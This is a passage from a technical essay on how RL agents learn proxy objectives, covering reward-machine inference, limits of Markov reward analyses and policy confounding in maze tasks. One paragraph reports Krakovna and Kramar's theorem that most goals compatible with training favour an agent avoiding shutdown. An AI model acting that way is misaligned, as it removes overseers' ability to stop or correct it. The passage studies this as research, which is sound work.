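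For this argument, Xu and colleagues require episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1) - 1$ steps, where $|U|$ is the number of memory states in the true machine. For the corridor, this is 511 steps. Their office experiments used a grid of 108 cells, for which the formula gives a minimum of more than $10^{33}$ steps, but their episodes lasted 1,000. Although the proof doesn't cover those experiments, the agent still learned optimal policies, so the condition is far stricter than necessary in practice.

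#### Small samples that are enough

Some learners, such as RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, need only a few histories if these are well chosen. Xu and colleagues adapted RPNI to reward machines, and this version was the faster method in their experiments. It first builds a tree with a separate memory state for every recorded history and each of its prefixes. It then tries to merge memory states one pair at a time, reversing any merge that conflicts with a recorded reward. If a memory state has no recorded transition for an event, the algorithm sends that event to a sink state with an arbitrary fixed reward.

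A characteristic sample is a finite set of labelled histories from which such an algorithm recovers the correct machine, and from which it still does so when someone adds more correctly labelled histories. RPNI has characteristic samples whose size grows only polynomially with the number of memory states. For the intended task in the corridor, these four histories are enough:

| Recorded history | Rewards |
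|---|---|
| door, door, key, door | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| key, key, door | 0, 0, 1 |
| key, door, key, key, door | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| key, door, door, key, door | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The algorithm first tries to merge the state after "key" with the initial state, but the merge fails because "door" earns 1 after "key" and 0 in the initial state. The state after "door" merges with the initial state, and the state after "key, key" merges with the one after "key". The state after "key, door" conflicts with both the initial state and the state after "key", so it stays separate, and every later event leaves the machine there. The algorithm has built the intended three-state machine, the only machine with three or fewer memory states that fits the four histories.

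The original corridor can produce every history in this sample except the first. Without that history, the algorithm merges the state after "key" with the initial state and outputs the two-state door-alone machine, a proxy, instead of the machine for the intended task. No other machine with one or two memory states fits the remaining three histories.

A teacher who knows the intended task can construct a characteristic sample. Nobody does this in ordinary reward-driven training, because the histories depend on what the environment permits and what the agent does.

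#### Asking for the missing history

In Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987), the learner gets the information it needs by querying a teacher. In a membership query, it asks whether the target accepts any history it chooses. In an equivalence query, it proposes a machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a history on which it is wrong. L\* organises the answers in a table of histories and continuations, in effect running Myhill-Nerode tests until no new class appears. It always recovers the smallest correct machine, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of memory states and the length of the longest counterexample.

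In the corridor, L\* would query the single event "door" in its first round, and the answer, "not accepted", would eliminate the door-alone machine. Ordinary training rules out both kinds of query. The agent can learn the reward for a history only by producing it, which it can't do for "door" in the original corridor. It also has no teacher to compare its objective with the intended one. An unexpected reward can reveal a mistake, but only on a history that the agent has just produced.

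### How the agent's behaviour narrows the sample

Even when an environment permits every order of events, the agent's policy affects which histories the agent collects. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that alternates between learning an automaton and learning a policy that uses it. The system infers a new automaton only when the agent meets a sequence of events that the current one classifies wrongly, so it keeps a proxy that correctly classifies every sequence the agent meets. The learned automata led to average rewards comparable to those from handcrafted ones, but the comparison was made on the tasks where the agents learned them.

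The feedback can keep a wrong hypothesis in place. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 of the original corridor, between the key and the door, so that every order of events is possible, and its current machine is the key-first one, in which visiting the door before the key spoils the episode. This machine has three memory states, as few as the intended one. Its best plan is to step left for the key and then walk right to the door, which earns 1 after four steps, exactly as the machine predicts. Only histories in which the agent visits the door first, then the key, and then the door again can expose the error.

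If the agent picks a direction at random on 10% of its steps and otherwise follows its plan, it reaches the door first in about one episode in 380. It must then walk to the key and back, although its machine predicts no further reward for doing so. The agent would eventually discover the mistake if it kept exploring at random, but not if it stopped exploring after training.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) raise this difficulty for their own system, which also alternates between the two kinds of learning. When the agent follows its current reward machine, its histories mostly follow nearly optimal paths. It may collect successful histories along only one path and miss the failed and unfinished histories that would show which intermediate memory states the task needs. They present this as a reason for their design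 and don't measure how often it happens.

One solution is to generate extra examples from the current machine and mix them with the agent's own. In a task where the agent had to touch four coloured balls in sequence, using sensors with 80% accuracy, these examples made learning considerably faster. They preserve what the machine has already learned, which helps when the learner might otherwise mistake rare but correct histories for sensor errors. But the current machine supplies both the examples and their labels, so the examples can't contradict it.

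Noisy rewards cause a separate problem, because the learners described so far treat every recorded reward as exact. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that with noisy rewards there may be no machine that fits the data, or the learner may produce a huge machine that encodes the noise. They replace each fixed reward with a probability distribution and count a machine as consistent if every observed reward lies within a known distance of its predicted average. This works only if the noise in one reward can't completely hide the difference between it and another. For example, the method can't reliably separate a reward drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.2 from one drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The corridor's rewards are exact, so noise doesn't cause the ambiguity there.

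### Preferring the smallest machine

If several machines fit the training histories, a learner might choose the smallest. Xu and colleagues call this an Occam's razor strategy, and their convergence proof depends on it because it keeps the inferred machines from becoming larger than the true one. For simplicity, they write as though there were only one correct machine, but correct machines may differ on histories that the environment rules out. This difference matters once someone moves the key, which can make those histories possible.

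In the original corridor, the door-alone machine is the only consistent acceptor of minimum size. The history "key" is rejected and "key, door" is accepted, so the machine needs at least two memory states. With exactly two, the initial state must be the rejecting one. "Key" must keep the machine there, and "door" must move it to the accepting state. Every extension of "key, door" is also accepted, so the machine can never leave the accepting state, which fixes the remaining transitions.

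Parac and colleagues describe a corresponding case in the office grid. If the agent can reach the office only after passing the coffee location, any method that looks for a minimal machine would learn that the task is just to reach the office, even though it also requires coffee. They infer this from the method and report no experiment on it.

They suggest adding negative examples, which are histories that the proposed machine would accept but that can't occur in the environment. An earlier method generates such histories up to a chosen length and repeats the learning until none remain. In the corridor, this would eliminate the door-alone machine because it accepts "door". With a maximum length of two, exactly two of the three-state machines survive, the intended one and the key-first one, and the data don't distinguish between them. With a maximum length of three, only the key-first machine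 would remain, because the intended machine accepts "door, key, door", a history the original corridor can't produce.

The remedy fails here because it assumes that histories that are impossible in training should receive no reward. This assumption is sensible if the goal is a machine that closely describes the training environment, but a designer who plans to swap the key and the door needs to know what the task requires on those histories.

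A preference for small machines would give the right answer if the designer wanted the agent to reach the door and didn't care about the key. That designer's training data would be identical to the data from a designer who did care about the key, so no rule that selects a machine from the data alone can be right in both cases. The preference helps only when there is a reason, independent of the data, to think that the smallest machine that fits the data represents the intended task.

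What counts as "smallest" also depends on how the learner represents the task. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) represents a task as several small automata that must all accept a history. In one example, two ordering requirements each have their own small automaton, while a single automaton for both needs nine states. Collections of automata can't always be ranked by size, because their size isn't a single number. For example, a pair with three states each is neither clearly smaller nor clearly larger than a pair with two and four states.

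Representing a task as a collection of automata instead of a single one can change what a learner infers. Lauffer and colleagues reran an earlier experiment in which the learner received no rewards and watched an expert cross a windy grid. The earlier single automaton allowed an order of visits that the task ruled out, while their collection captured the task exactly. Using a collection wouldn't help in the corridor, because the door-alone machine is already a collection of one and has only two states.

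Finding the smallest machine is also hard. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, as Gold showed for finite automata in 1978. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Lauffer and colleagues cite a result that even approximating the smallest size is computationally hard in general. Practical learners therefore often use a heuristic such as merging states, which returns a machine that fits but may not be the smallest.

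Some learners accept a few errors in exchange for a smaller machine, so they can choose a proxy even when the data contain a history that distinguishes it from the task. Parac and colleagues give an example in which visiting either A or B counts as success. The agent has succeeded once each way, and their scoring rule gives a penalty of 5 for ignoring either success and 6 for adding a transition to the machine. The learner keeps a machine that recognises only A, because the penalty for adding a transition to explain the success at B is larger than the penalty for ignoring it.

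A related effect appeared in an experiment where the agent had to collect coffee and mail in either order and take them to the office. A penalty budget controlled how much the learner lost by ignoring examples. With budgets of 100 or 200, the learner favoured small machines so strongly that the agent couldn't complete the task reliably. The main experiments used a budget of 3,200.

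## What analyses based on Markov rewards leave out

Algorithms that infer reward machines choose among objectives with memory, but several theoretical analyses of ambiguous rewards consider only Markov rewards, so they can overlook order-dependent proxies. These analyses address two separate questions: whether a designer can express a task as a Markov reward, and which Markov rewards fit the training evidence. For example, no Markov reward on the agent's location expresses the key-and-door task in general, but one fits it perfectly in the original corridor.

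### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Whether a reward expresses a task depends on what counts as a task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three possibilities for a finite environment with a single start state:

- A task can be a set of acceptable policies. The reward must then make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.
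- A task can be an ordering of policies, possibly with some pairs left unranked. The expected returns must then follow that ordering.
- A task can be an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which lets a designer prefer a safe arrival within thirty steps to a quick but risky one. The discounted returns of the trajectories must then follow that ordering.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that each kind of task it considers includes examples that no Markov reward can express. In one example, the environment has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. The two acceptable policies are to take $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second, or the reverse.

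The difficulty is easy to see if the environment alternates between the two states whatever the agent does. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for actions in the two states. A policy that chooses $x$ in the first state and $y$ in the second has the return

$$V(x, y) = \frac{r_0(x) + \gamma\, r_1(y)}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

Each state contributes separately to this return, so

$$V(a, b) + V(b, a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b).$$

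Suppose both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, $M$. The left side is then $2M$. Neither unacceptable policy can have a return above $M$, so each must have a return of exactly $M$. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal too.

A reward with memory solves the problem. A reward machine can store the agent's last action and give a reward of 1 whenever the next action differs. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 at every step after the first, and the other two earn nothing.

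These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that had one was smaller when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

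Skalse and Abate (*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, 2024) count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies as the task does. Training rarely finds an optimal policy in complex environments, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters too. If a task were just one deterministic policy on the given states, some Markov reward would always express it.

Under the stricter requirement, they find that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in three broad classes. In a multi-objective task, the designer combines several rewards by some rule, and a Markov reward can express the combination only if it amounts to a weighted sum. The smaller of two rewards is not a weighted sum, and when the agent tries to maximize it, the best next action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received.

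In a risk-sensitive task, the designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such preferences by applying a concave function to the return, which keeps the ranking of outcomes but makes large returns count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma \geq 0.5$ and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions identically, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The concave function needed here does not have that form, so no Markov reward can produce the transformed return.

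A modal task concerns what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and write a Markov reward from that list. But no single Markov reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible. Memory wouldn't help, because an event history records only what happened.

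These results all concern what a designer can express with a Markov reward. A designer could use them to spot a limitation when a corridor lets the agent reach the key and door in either order, but they don't show which objective an agent learns when it trains in a corridor that allows only one order.

### Which Markov rewards fit the evidence

A reward function is partially identifiable if the evidence rules out some candidates but leaves more than one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this problem for algorithms that infer a reward from evidence such as demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. They fix a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$, and take as candidates all functions

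$$R : S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}.$$

A source of evidence is a function $f$ of the reward. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes $f(R^*)$ and may infer any $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every such $R'$ leads to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

Suppose the learner sees every possible episode together with its exact return. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of freedom remain. The learner can't determine rewards for transitions that never occur, and it can't detect potential shaping, which changes the reward to

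$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and is zero at the start and in terminal states. Over an episode, each $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ cancels the $-\Phi(s')$ from the next step, so the return stays the same. Potential shaping also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

If we see only the trajectories of an optimal policy, many more reward functions remain possible. Rewards in states that the policy never visits can take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the observed path.

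Krakovna and Kramar apply a similar idea to the objective of a trained agent. Each goal in their training-compatible goal set assigns a reward to every environment state and makes the agent's actions in training optimal. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so rearranging them turns one compatible goal into another.

They use this freedom to study an agent that reaches a new state and can choose to shut down. Their theorem assumes non-negative rewards, a discount factor close to 1, and no way back from the new state to any state seen in training. If the agent could reach $n$ other states that it can keep revisiting, at least a share $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, a result that comes entirely from the states not visited in training.

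### A single candidate in the corridor

Suppose that episodes in the original corridor end when the reward arrives. The agent always passes the key first, so its first arrival in cell 5 earns 1 and ends the episode. On every attainable history, the intended task gives exactly the same rewards as

$$R_{\text{door}}(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = 4 \text{ and } s' = 5, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

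$R_{\text{door}}$ is a Markov reward for reaching the door. An agent that has tried every move knows the reward for each transition, so $R_{\text{door}}$ is the only Markov reward that fits what it has observed. A learner that sees only the return of each episode can't rule out shaped versions of $R_{\text{door}}$, but they all have the same optimal policy, to walk right.

Suppose the agent instead starts in cell 4, with the key and the door where they were. This adds no new cells or transitions between cells. The best first step is to the right under every candidate. The training-compatible goal set leads to the same prediction. The agent stepped right from cell 4 during training, so every goal in the set makes that step optimal.

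The intended task requires a step to the left, towards the key. An analyst who used either method would find a single answer for what the agent should do from cell 4, and it would be wrong. The any-order objective is also missing from the list. An agent with that objective moves right from cell 4 on its way to the door and left on its way back to the key. Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so no Markov reward on the cells could make this behaviour better than all others.

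The general argument has three premises:

1. The analysis fixes a set of states and considers only rewards that depend on the current transition between those states.
2. From these candidates, it keeps the ones that fit the training data.
3. Some objectives that also fit the training data need memory that the states don't contain.

The list therefore omits those objectives, however much data there is. Even if the same behaviour is optimal under every listed reward in a new situation, a different behaviour may be optimal under an omitted objective. The definitions used by Skalse and colleagues and by Krakovna and Kramar satisfy the first two premises, and the corridor is an example of the third.

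None of this contradicts the theorems, whose scope the researchers state. Skalse and colleagues note that dropping the Markov assumption would admit a broader space of rewards and new kinds of ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment of the same problem, leaves environments with partial observability or non-Markovian dynamics to future work. Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length that arbitrary history-based rewards are hard to learn. Reward machines avoid much of this difficulty.

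In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) check the data for signs that memory is needed by looking for reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state appear twice with different rewards. Their algorithm starts without memory. When it finds a conflict, it searches for a small reward machine that accounts for all the conflicts recorded so far.

In the original corridor, every step from cell 4 into cell 5 earns 1, so no conflict occurs and the algorithm would never add memory. If the agent instead trained from cell 4, the same step would earn 0 without the key and 1 with it, and a single episode with the history "door, key, door" would contain the conflict.

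A related effect appeared in the coffee-delivery task when Hyde and Santos compared neural networks with and without memory. The network without memory did as well as the others. They attribute this to the shortest path to the office passing over the coffee tile, which made memory unnecessary for good behaviour. But the agent could also reach the office without coffee, unlike in the corridor, so exploration could still reveal a conflict. In a separate experiment on this task, their algorithm inferred the correct two memory states from about four conflicting episodes.

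### Adding memory to the state

A defender of Markov analyses can reply that these analyses leave nothing out if the state space is large enough. The product of an environment and a reward machine is an ordinary MDP, so every theorem about partial identifiability applies to it. On this view, the corridor example shows only that the analyst chose too small a state space.

This objection is mathematically correct, and the method it describes works in practice. Hyde and Santos's algorithm learns such an enlarged state space and runs ordinary Q-learning on it. But to enlarge the state space, the analyst has to know which memory to add, and the agent's objective determines which memory is needed.

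The obvious choice is the memory of the intended machine, because the designer knows it. That machine is in $u_0$ both before anything has happened and after the agent has visited the door without the key. The difference between these two histories matters for the any-order objective but not for the intended task, which in both cases still requires the agent to collect the key and then reach the door.

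Suppose an agent starts in cell 4 and later steps from cell 3 into cell 2, where it collects the key. The any-order objective gives this step a reward of 1 if the agent visited the door first and 0 if it went straight to the key. In both cases the intended machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$. A Markov reward on the product of the environment and the intended machine must give that transition a single value, so it can't represent the any-order objective.

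The product can't represent the agent's behaviour either. On its first visit to cell 4 with the intended machine in $u_0$, the any-order agent steps right. After visiting the door, it returns to cell 4 with the machine still in $u_0$ and steps left. The cell and memory state are the same both times, but the best action is different. An analyst who added all the memory that the intended task requires would still leave the any-order proxy off the list.

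The gap between Markov rewards and the any-order proxy objective appears only if the environment lets the agent reach the key and the door in either order. In the swapped corridor the agent always reaches the door before the key, so a reward of 1 for the first key gives the same result as the proxy. An analyst who examined only that corridor would find a Markov reward that matches the proxy there but fails when the agent can reach the key first.

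If a suspected proxy has been written down, a joint product can represent both it and the intended objective. The product of the corridor with the intended and any-order machines distinguishes states with $(u_0, v_0)$ from those with $(u_0, v_2)$, so both rewards are Markov. Adding the key-first machine raises the maximum number of states from 72 to 288. Any finite collection of machines has such a product, but it represents only the proxies that someone thought to include.

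The analyst could instead make the state record the complete event history. With histories of up to five events, there are at most 6 × 63 = 378 combinations of cell and history, and every objective that depends on those events becomes a Markov reward. The list of objectives is then complete, but training in the original corridor leaves the rewards on door-first histories unconstrained. For every possible reaction to such a history, the list therefore contains an objective under which that reaction is optimal. To predict what the agent will do, the analyst must also assume something about which objectives the learner is more likely to acquire.

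Memory states learned from data may not capture the distinctions a task requires. Hyde and Santos gave their algorithm a task in which the agent must take coffee and mail to the office, collecting them in either order. A machine that tracks both orders needs four memory states before the delivery, but over ten trials the inferred machines averaged about 3.2. They explain that the agent occasionally settled on one order and ignored the other, and tracking only one order required fewer states.

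The agents still learned to perform optimally in their training environment without the missing distinctions. Those distinctions might matter if someone later blocked the route to the coffee until the agent had fetched the mail. Any analysis that used one of these smaller machines to enlarge the state space would leave out the same distinctions.

### What a Markov analysis can still detect

A Markov analysis detects the door-alone proxy. If episodes end when the reward arrives, this proxy is $R_{\text{door}}$, the only candidate left in the original corridor. An analyst comparing it with the designer's instructions would notice that it ignores the key, and could predict that an agent starting in cell 4 might go straight to the door. A learner that prefers small machines would choose this proxy, so detecting it is useful even though the analysis misses the any-order and key-first proxies.

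Adding the positions of the key and the door to the state reveals more Markov proxies. "Go to cell 5" and "go to the door" both fit training in the original corridor but lead to different cells after the swap. They correspond to going to the end of the level and getting the coin in CoinRun, an example Krakovna and Kramar use to illustrate their goal set.

Markov candidates can also disagree about new environments when the states and actions remain the same. Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1, and the evidence determines only that its expected reward is 1. A reward of 1 for either outcome fits. So does a reward of 2 for success and −8 for a slip, because

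$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.$$

If slips become twice as likely, the expected reward remains 1 in one case but falls to $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-8) = 0$ in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities change, for any value one picks, some reward that fits the old evidence has that expected value in the new environment.

The result applies to evidence, such as demonstrations by an optimal agent, that depends on the reward only through its expected value for each action. It doesn't apply to a learner that observes the reward for each outcome separately. Skalse and Abate show in their longer treatment that changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem.

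If two Markov rewards fit the evidence but recommend different behaviour in a new environment, the agent's behaviour there is ambiguous, whatever other objectives the analysis omits. Agreement among the candidate rewards is weaker evidence about how the agent will behave, because the agent might have acquired an objective that is not among them.

The omission disappears if the environment's own state records the relevant events. Suppose that the agent's inventory shows whether it has collected the key, and the door stays visibly ajar after the agent's first visit. With these two records, all four corridor objectives are Markov rewards on at most 6 × 4 = 24 states:

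| Objective | When it gives a reward of 1 | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | at the door, if the agent has the key | key |
| Any order | when the agent has reached both for the first time | key and door |
| Door alone | on the first visit to the door | door |
| Key first | on the first visit to the door, if the agent has the key | key and door |

An inventory alone is enough for the intended task but not for the any-order or key-first proxies. This is probably common, because designers have a reason to display what the intended task requires but not what only a proxy would use.

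Even when the state includes both records, an agent training in the original corridor never sees a door ajar while it lacks the key. Krakovna and Kramar's method would correctly classify those states as unvisited and leave their rewards unconstrained. All four objectives would then be possible, but the analysis still couldn't determine which one the agent had learned.

Recording whether events have occurred may not be enough for other tasks. In the patrol task, four marks showing which rooms the agent has visited would be the same after ABCD and ACBD, but the patrol machine rewards only ABCD. To make every history-based reward Markov, the state must record the whole path, as it does in a tree-shaped environment, where different paths never lead to the same state. Skalse and Abate's paper on the limitations of Markov rewards notes that a Markov reward can express risk-averse preferences in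 such trees. They add that writing this reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it wouldn't induce the same behaviour in a different one.

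## How an agent's routine can make memory unnecessary

In a tree-shaped environment, an agent's location reveals the whole path that led there. If an agent always takes the same routes, its location also shows what happened earlier, even in an environment that allows many other routes. The agent can then act correctly without memory, but it can fail when something pushes it onto another route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the cause of this failure policy confounding. As a policy settles, the agent sees fewer distinct trajectories, and on those a simple cue can replace memory of the past.

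### Two paths through a maze

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left end, where it receives a green or purple signal. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. It always observes its location, but it observes the signal only at the start. A reward machine for this task needs a separate memory state for each colour, because the reward at each goal depends on the signal.

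Early in training, the agent may enter any cell after either signal, so the signal's colour can't be inferred from the agent's location. Later it finds a short route to each goal. It moves up and follows the upper path after a green signal, and moves down and follows the lower path after a purple one. The two paths share no cells after the start, so an agent on the upper path must have received the green signal. From its second step onwards, the agent can choose every action by location alone and still earn the highest possible return.

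This depends on which routes the agent settles on. The maze has other equally short routes, and an agent whose green and purple routes overlapped would still have to remember the signal.

### Representations that need to work only on the routine

Let $s$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode, and let $\Phi(s)$ be a representation that keeps only some of those variables. Suau and colleagues call $\Phi$ Markov if, for all $s$, $s'$ and $a$,

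$$R(s, a) = R(\Phi(s), a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s'' :\, \Phi(s'') = \Phi(s')} T(s'' \mid s, a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s), a),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. In words, the discarded variables would not help to predict the next reward or the next value of the representation. In the Frozen T-Maze, the signal and the current location together satisfy these conditions. Location alone doesn't, because arriving at the green goal can earn 1 or lose 1.

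To be $\pi$-Markov, a representation only has to meet the same conditions for the states that the policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. Under the two-path routine, location alone is $\pi$-Markov from the second step onwards.

Suau and colleagues compare the two definitions in a proposition about minimal Markov representations, which would stop being Markov if they lost any variable. For every such representation and every policy, there is a $\pi$-Markov representation that uses no additional variables, and for some policies there is one that uses fewer. The first part is true because conditions that hold in every state also hold in the visited ones. The maze is an example of the second part, and a policy of never moving is a more extreme example because its representation needs no variables at all.

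The paper calls a representation confounded by the policy if an intervention would change the rewards or transitions associated with it under that policy. For example, every arrival at the green goal earns 1 under the routine, but if an experimenter put the agent there regardless of its past, the reward could be 1 or −1. Whenever a policy allows an agent to drop a variable from a minimal Markov representation, the smaller representation is confounded.

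The cue that replaces memory can even be irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the number of steps taken determines its location. The agent could then choose its actions by a clock and ignore its location.

### When the routes have to meet

A routine can replace memory only if the environment lets the agent act so that its current observation shows which case it is in. The classic T-Maze, one of the tests in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), doesn't allow this. The agent's observations in the hallway and at the junction are the same after either signal, but the correct turn depends on the signal. Whatever its routine, the agent has to remember the signal until it reaches the junction.

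Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a general result of this kind for agents facing a hidden difference in how their actions work. Suppose that in both of two cases every near-optimal policy reaches the same state with probability at least $\rho$, by time $T$ at the latest. Suppose also that the good actions there are different in the two cases and beat all others by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. If the agent's return in each case is within

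$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

of the best possible, its memory at that state must have a different distribution in the two cases. Otherwise its actions would have the same distribution in both, and no single distribution can give most of its probability to two sets of actions that don't overlap.

One experiment tested this at a T-junction where the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in some episodes. Over eight random seeds, agents without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes, and agents that also received a three-step window of history did so in 88%. Always choosing the same arm would have given 50%, but the agents without memory often remained at the junction until time ran out.

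The theorem doesn't directly cover the Frozen T-Maze, where the hidden difference is in the rewards, but the same reasoning explains why memory becomes unnecessary there. The green and purple routes have to share only the start cell, where the agent can see the signal.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, measure the least memory needed to reproduce a given expert, counting only the histories that the expert visits. By this measure, if both colours are equally likely, an expert that took the same path for both at first would need one bit of memory until the paths split, while an expert that follows the two-path routine needs none after the first step. The researchers also warn that a robot can store a fact in its pose, so success at a memory task doesn't prove that the robot has internal memory.

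The T-Maze agent's location plays the same role as the robot's pose. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study observations that guarantee an earlier observation occurred, as a folded page shows where a reader stopped. They prove that at least one entry can be removed from a history containing such an observation without losing information about what comes next. In the T-Maze, a position on the upper path guarantees the earlier observation only while the agent keeps to its routine.

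### The test on ice

The proposition shows that an agent can do without the signal, but not that a trained network will stop using it. To find out whether one would, Suau and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates a policy using episodes the current policy has just generated. Each network received a stack of recent observations that included the signal and had no recurrent connections, so "forgetting" here means ignoring part of the input.

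They then evaluated the agents in the same maze with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the upper or lower path slide to the other one. An agent in the original maze could make the same crossing by moving down or up twice, so the ice doesn't create any new trajectories.

Averaged over 10 trials, the return in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths. Suau and colleagues show the drop in a learning curve but don't give its size as a number. Apart from step penalties, ending at the wrong goal instead of the right one lowers the return by 2, as much as taking twenty steps. After a slide, walking back across the maze would therefore have been well worth the extra steps.

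To find the cause, the researchers ran a second experiment. At each cell, they gave the network its usual stack of observations, then the same stack with the signal's colour switched, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the upper right cell, where the agent has to choose between the goals, which showed that the network had learned to use the remembered signal there. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell kept growing.

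### Histories the agent stops producing

A proxy objective that gives 1 for reaching either goal matches the intended task's rewards in every episode of the settled routine. The two differ on the history "green signal, purple goal", which the agent could still produce but no longer does. They agree on the histories the agent visits, and its data no longer includes histories that distinguish them because it has learned the task well.

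Those histories did occur in training. The wandering agent sometimes reached the wrong goal and lost 1, so the either-goal objective doesn't fit the complete training record. But PPO discards old episodes after learning from them. For an algorithm like this, only recent histories matter, and they become less varied as the agent improves.

In the maze, continuing the exploration that the agents did early in training would have kept exposing the difference between the objectives, whereas no amount of exploration could have separated them in the original key-and-door corridor. The agent's policy creates the correlation in the maze, unlike in CoinRun, where the designers' level layout put the coin beside the right-hand wall.

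Suau and colleagues also tested a task called Key2Door, in which the agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. As in the variant of the key-and-door corridor where the agent starts between the key and the door, the agent can reach the door without the key but learns not to. The researchers trained PPO agents from a start near the key, then moved the starting point close to the door. The agents, used to having the key by the time they reached the door, did badly.

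### Keeping other trajectories in the data

The remedies in the original paper are all meant to keep a wider range of trajectories in the training data. One is to replace PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and learns from a buffer of past experiences. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences performed optimally in both the original and altered versions of the Frozen T-Maze and Key2Door, and still did so long after converging on the best policy. They received the same kind of stacked observations as the PPO agents, so the input contained enough information to cope with the ice.

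With a buffer of only 10,000 experiences, the agents' performance in the altered versions fell. Random exploration declined to zero over the first 20,000 steps, and the buffer dropped its oldest experiences first, so by step 30,000 the smaller buffer held no random moves.

Continued exploration can make up for a small buffer. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN agents with the 10,000-experience buffer coped with the ice if they kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. PPO agents also kept their performance if random actions replaced 20% of their choices. In Key2Door, however, added randomness didn't solve the problem. Randomness can also be dangerous in a physical system, and too much of it changes which policy is best.

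This problem also depends on the type of learner. A neural network uses the same weights for many histories, so thousands of updates on the routine can change what it does on other histories. A table with a separate entry for every history isn't exposed in the same way, because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

More exploration can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) found this with a DQN agent in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, although the extra exploration helped the agent in unfamiliar layouts. Their alternative, Explore-Go, has the agent explore for a random length of time at the start of each training episode. The agent then treats the place it has reached as its starting point and learns only from what follows. This improved results in new layouts for both DQN and PPO.

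In partially observable tasks, Explore-Go also clears the agent's history when exploration ends. If exploration had taken a T-Maze agent away from the start, clearing its history would erase the signal, and the agent could only guess. To use the method for a temporal task, a designer would have to keep the part of the history that the task depends on.

### Learning from Q-values or from advantages

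Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examines a different influence on whether the agent keeps using the relevant variable, namely the number by which an algorithm scales each update. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. They can measure this by the Q-value $Q^\pi(s, a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They can also use the advantage, which subtracts the average value of being in that situation. If the agent represents its situation only as $\Phi(s)$, the advantage is

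$$A^\pi_\Phi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(\Phi(s)),$$

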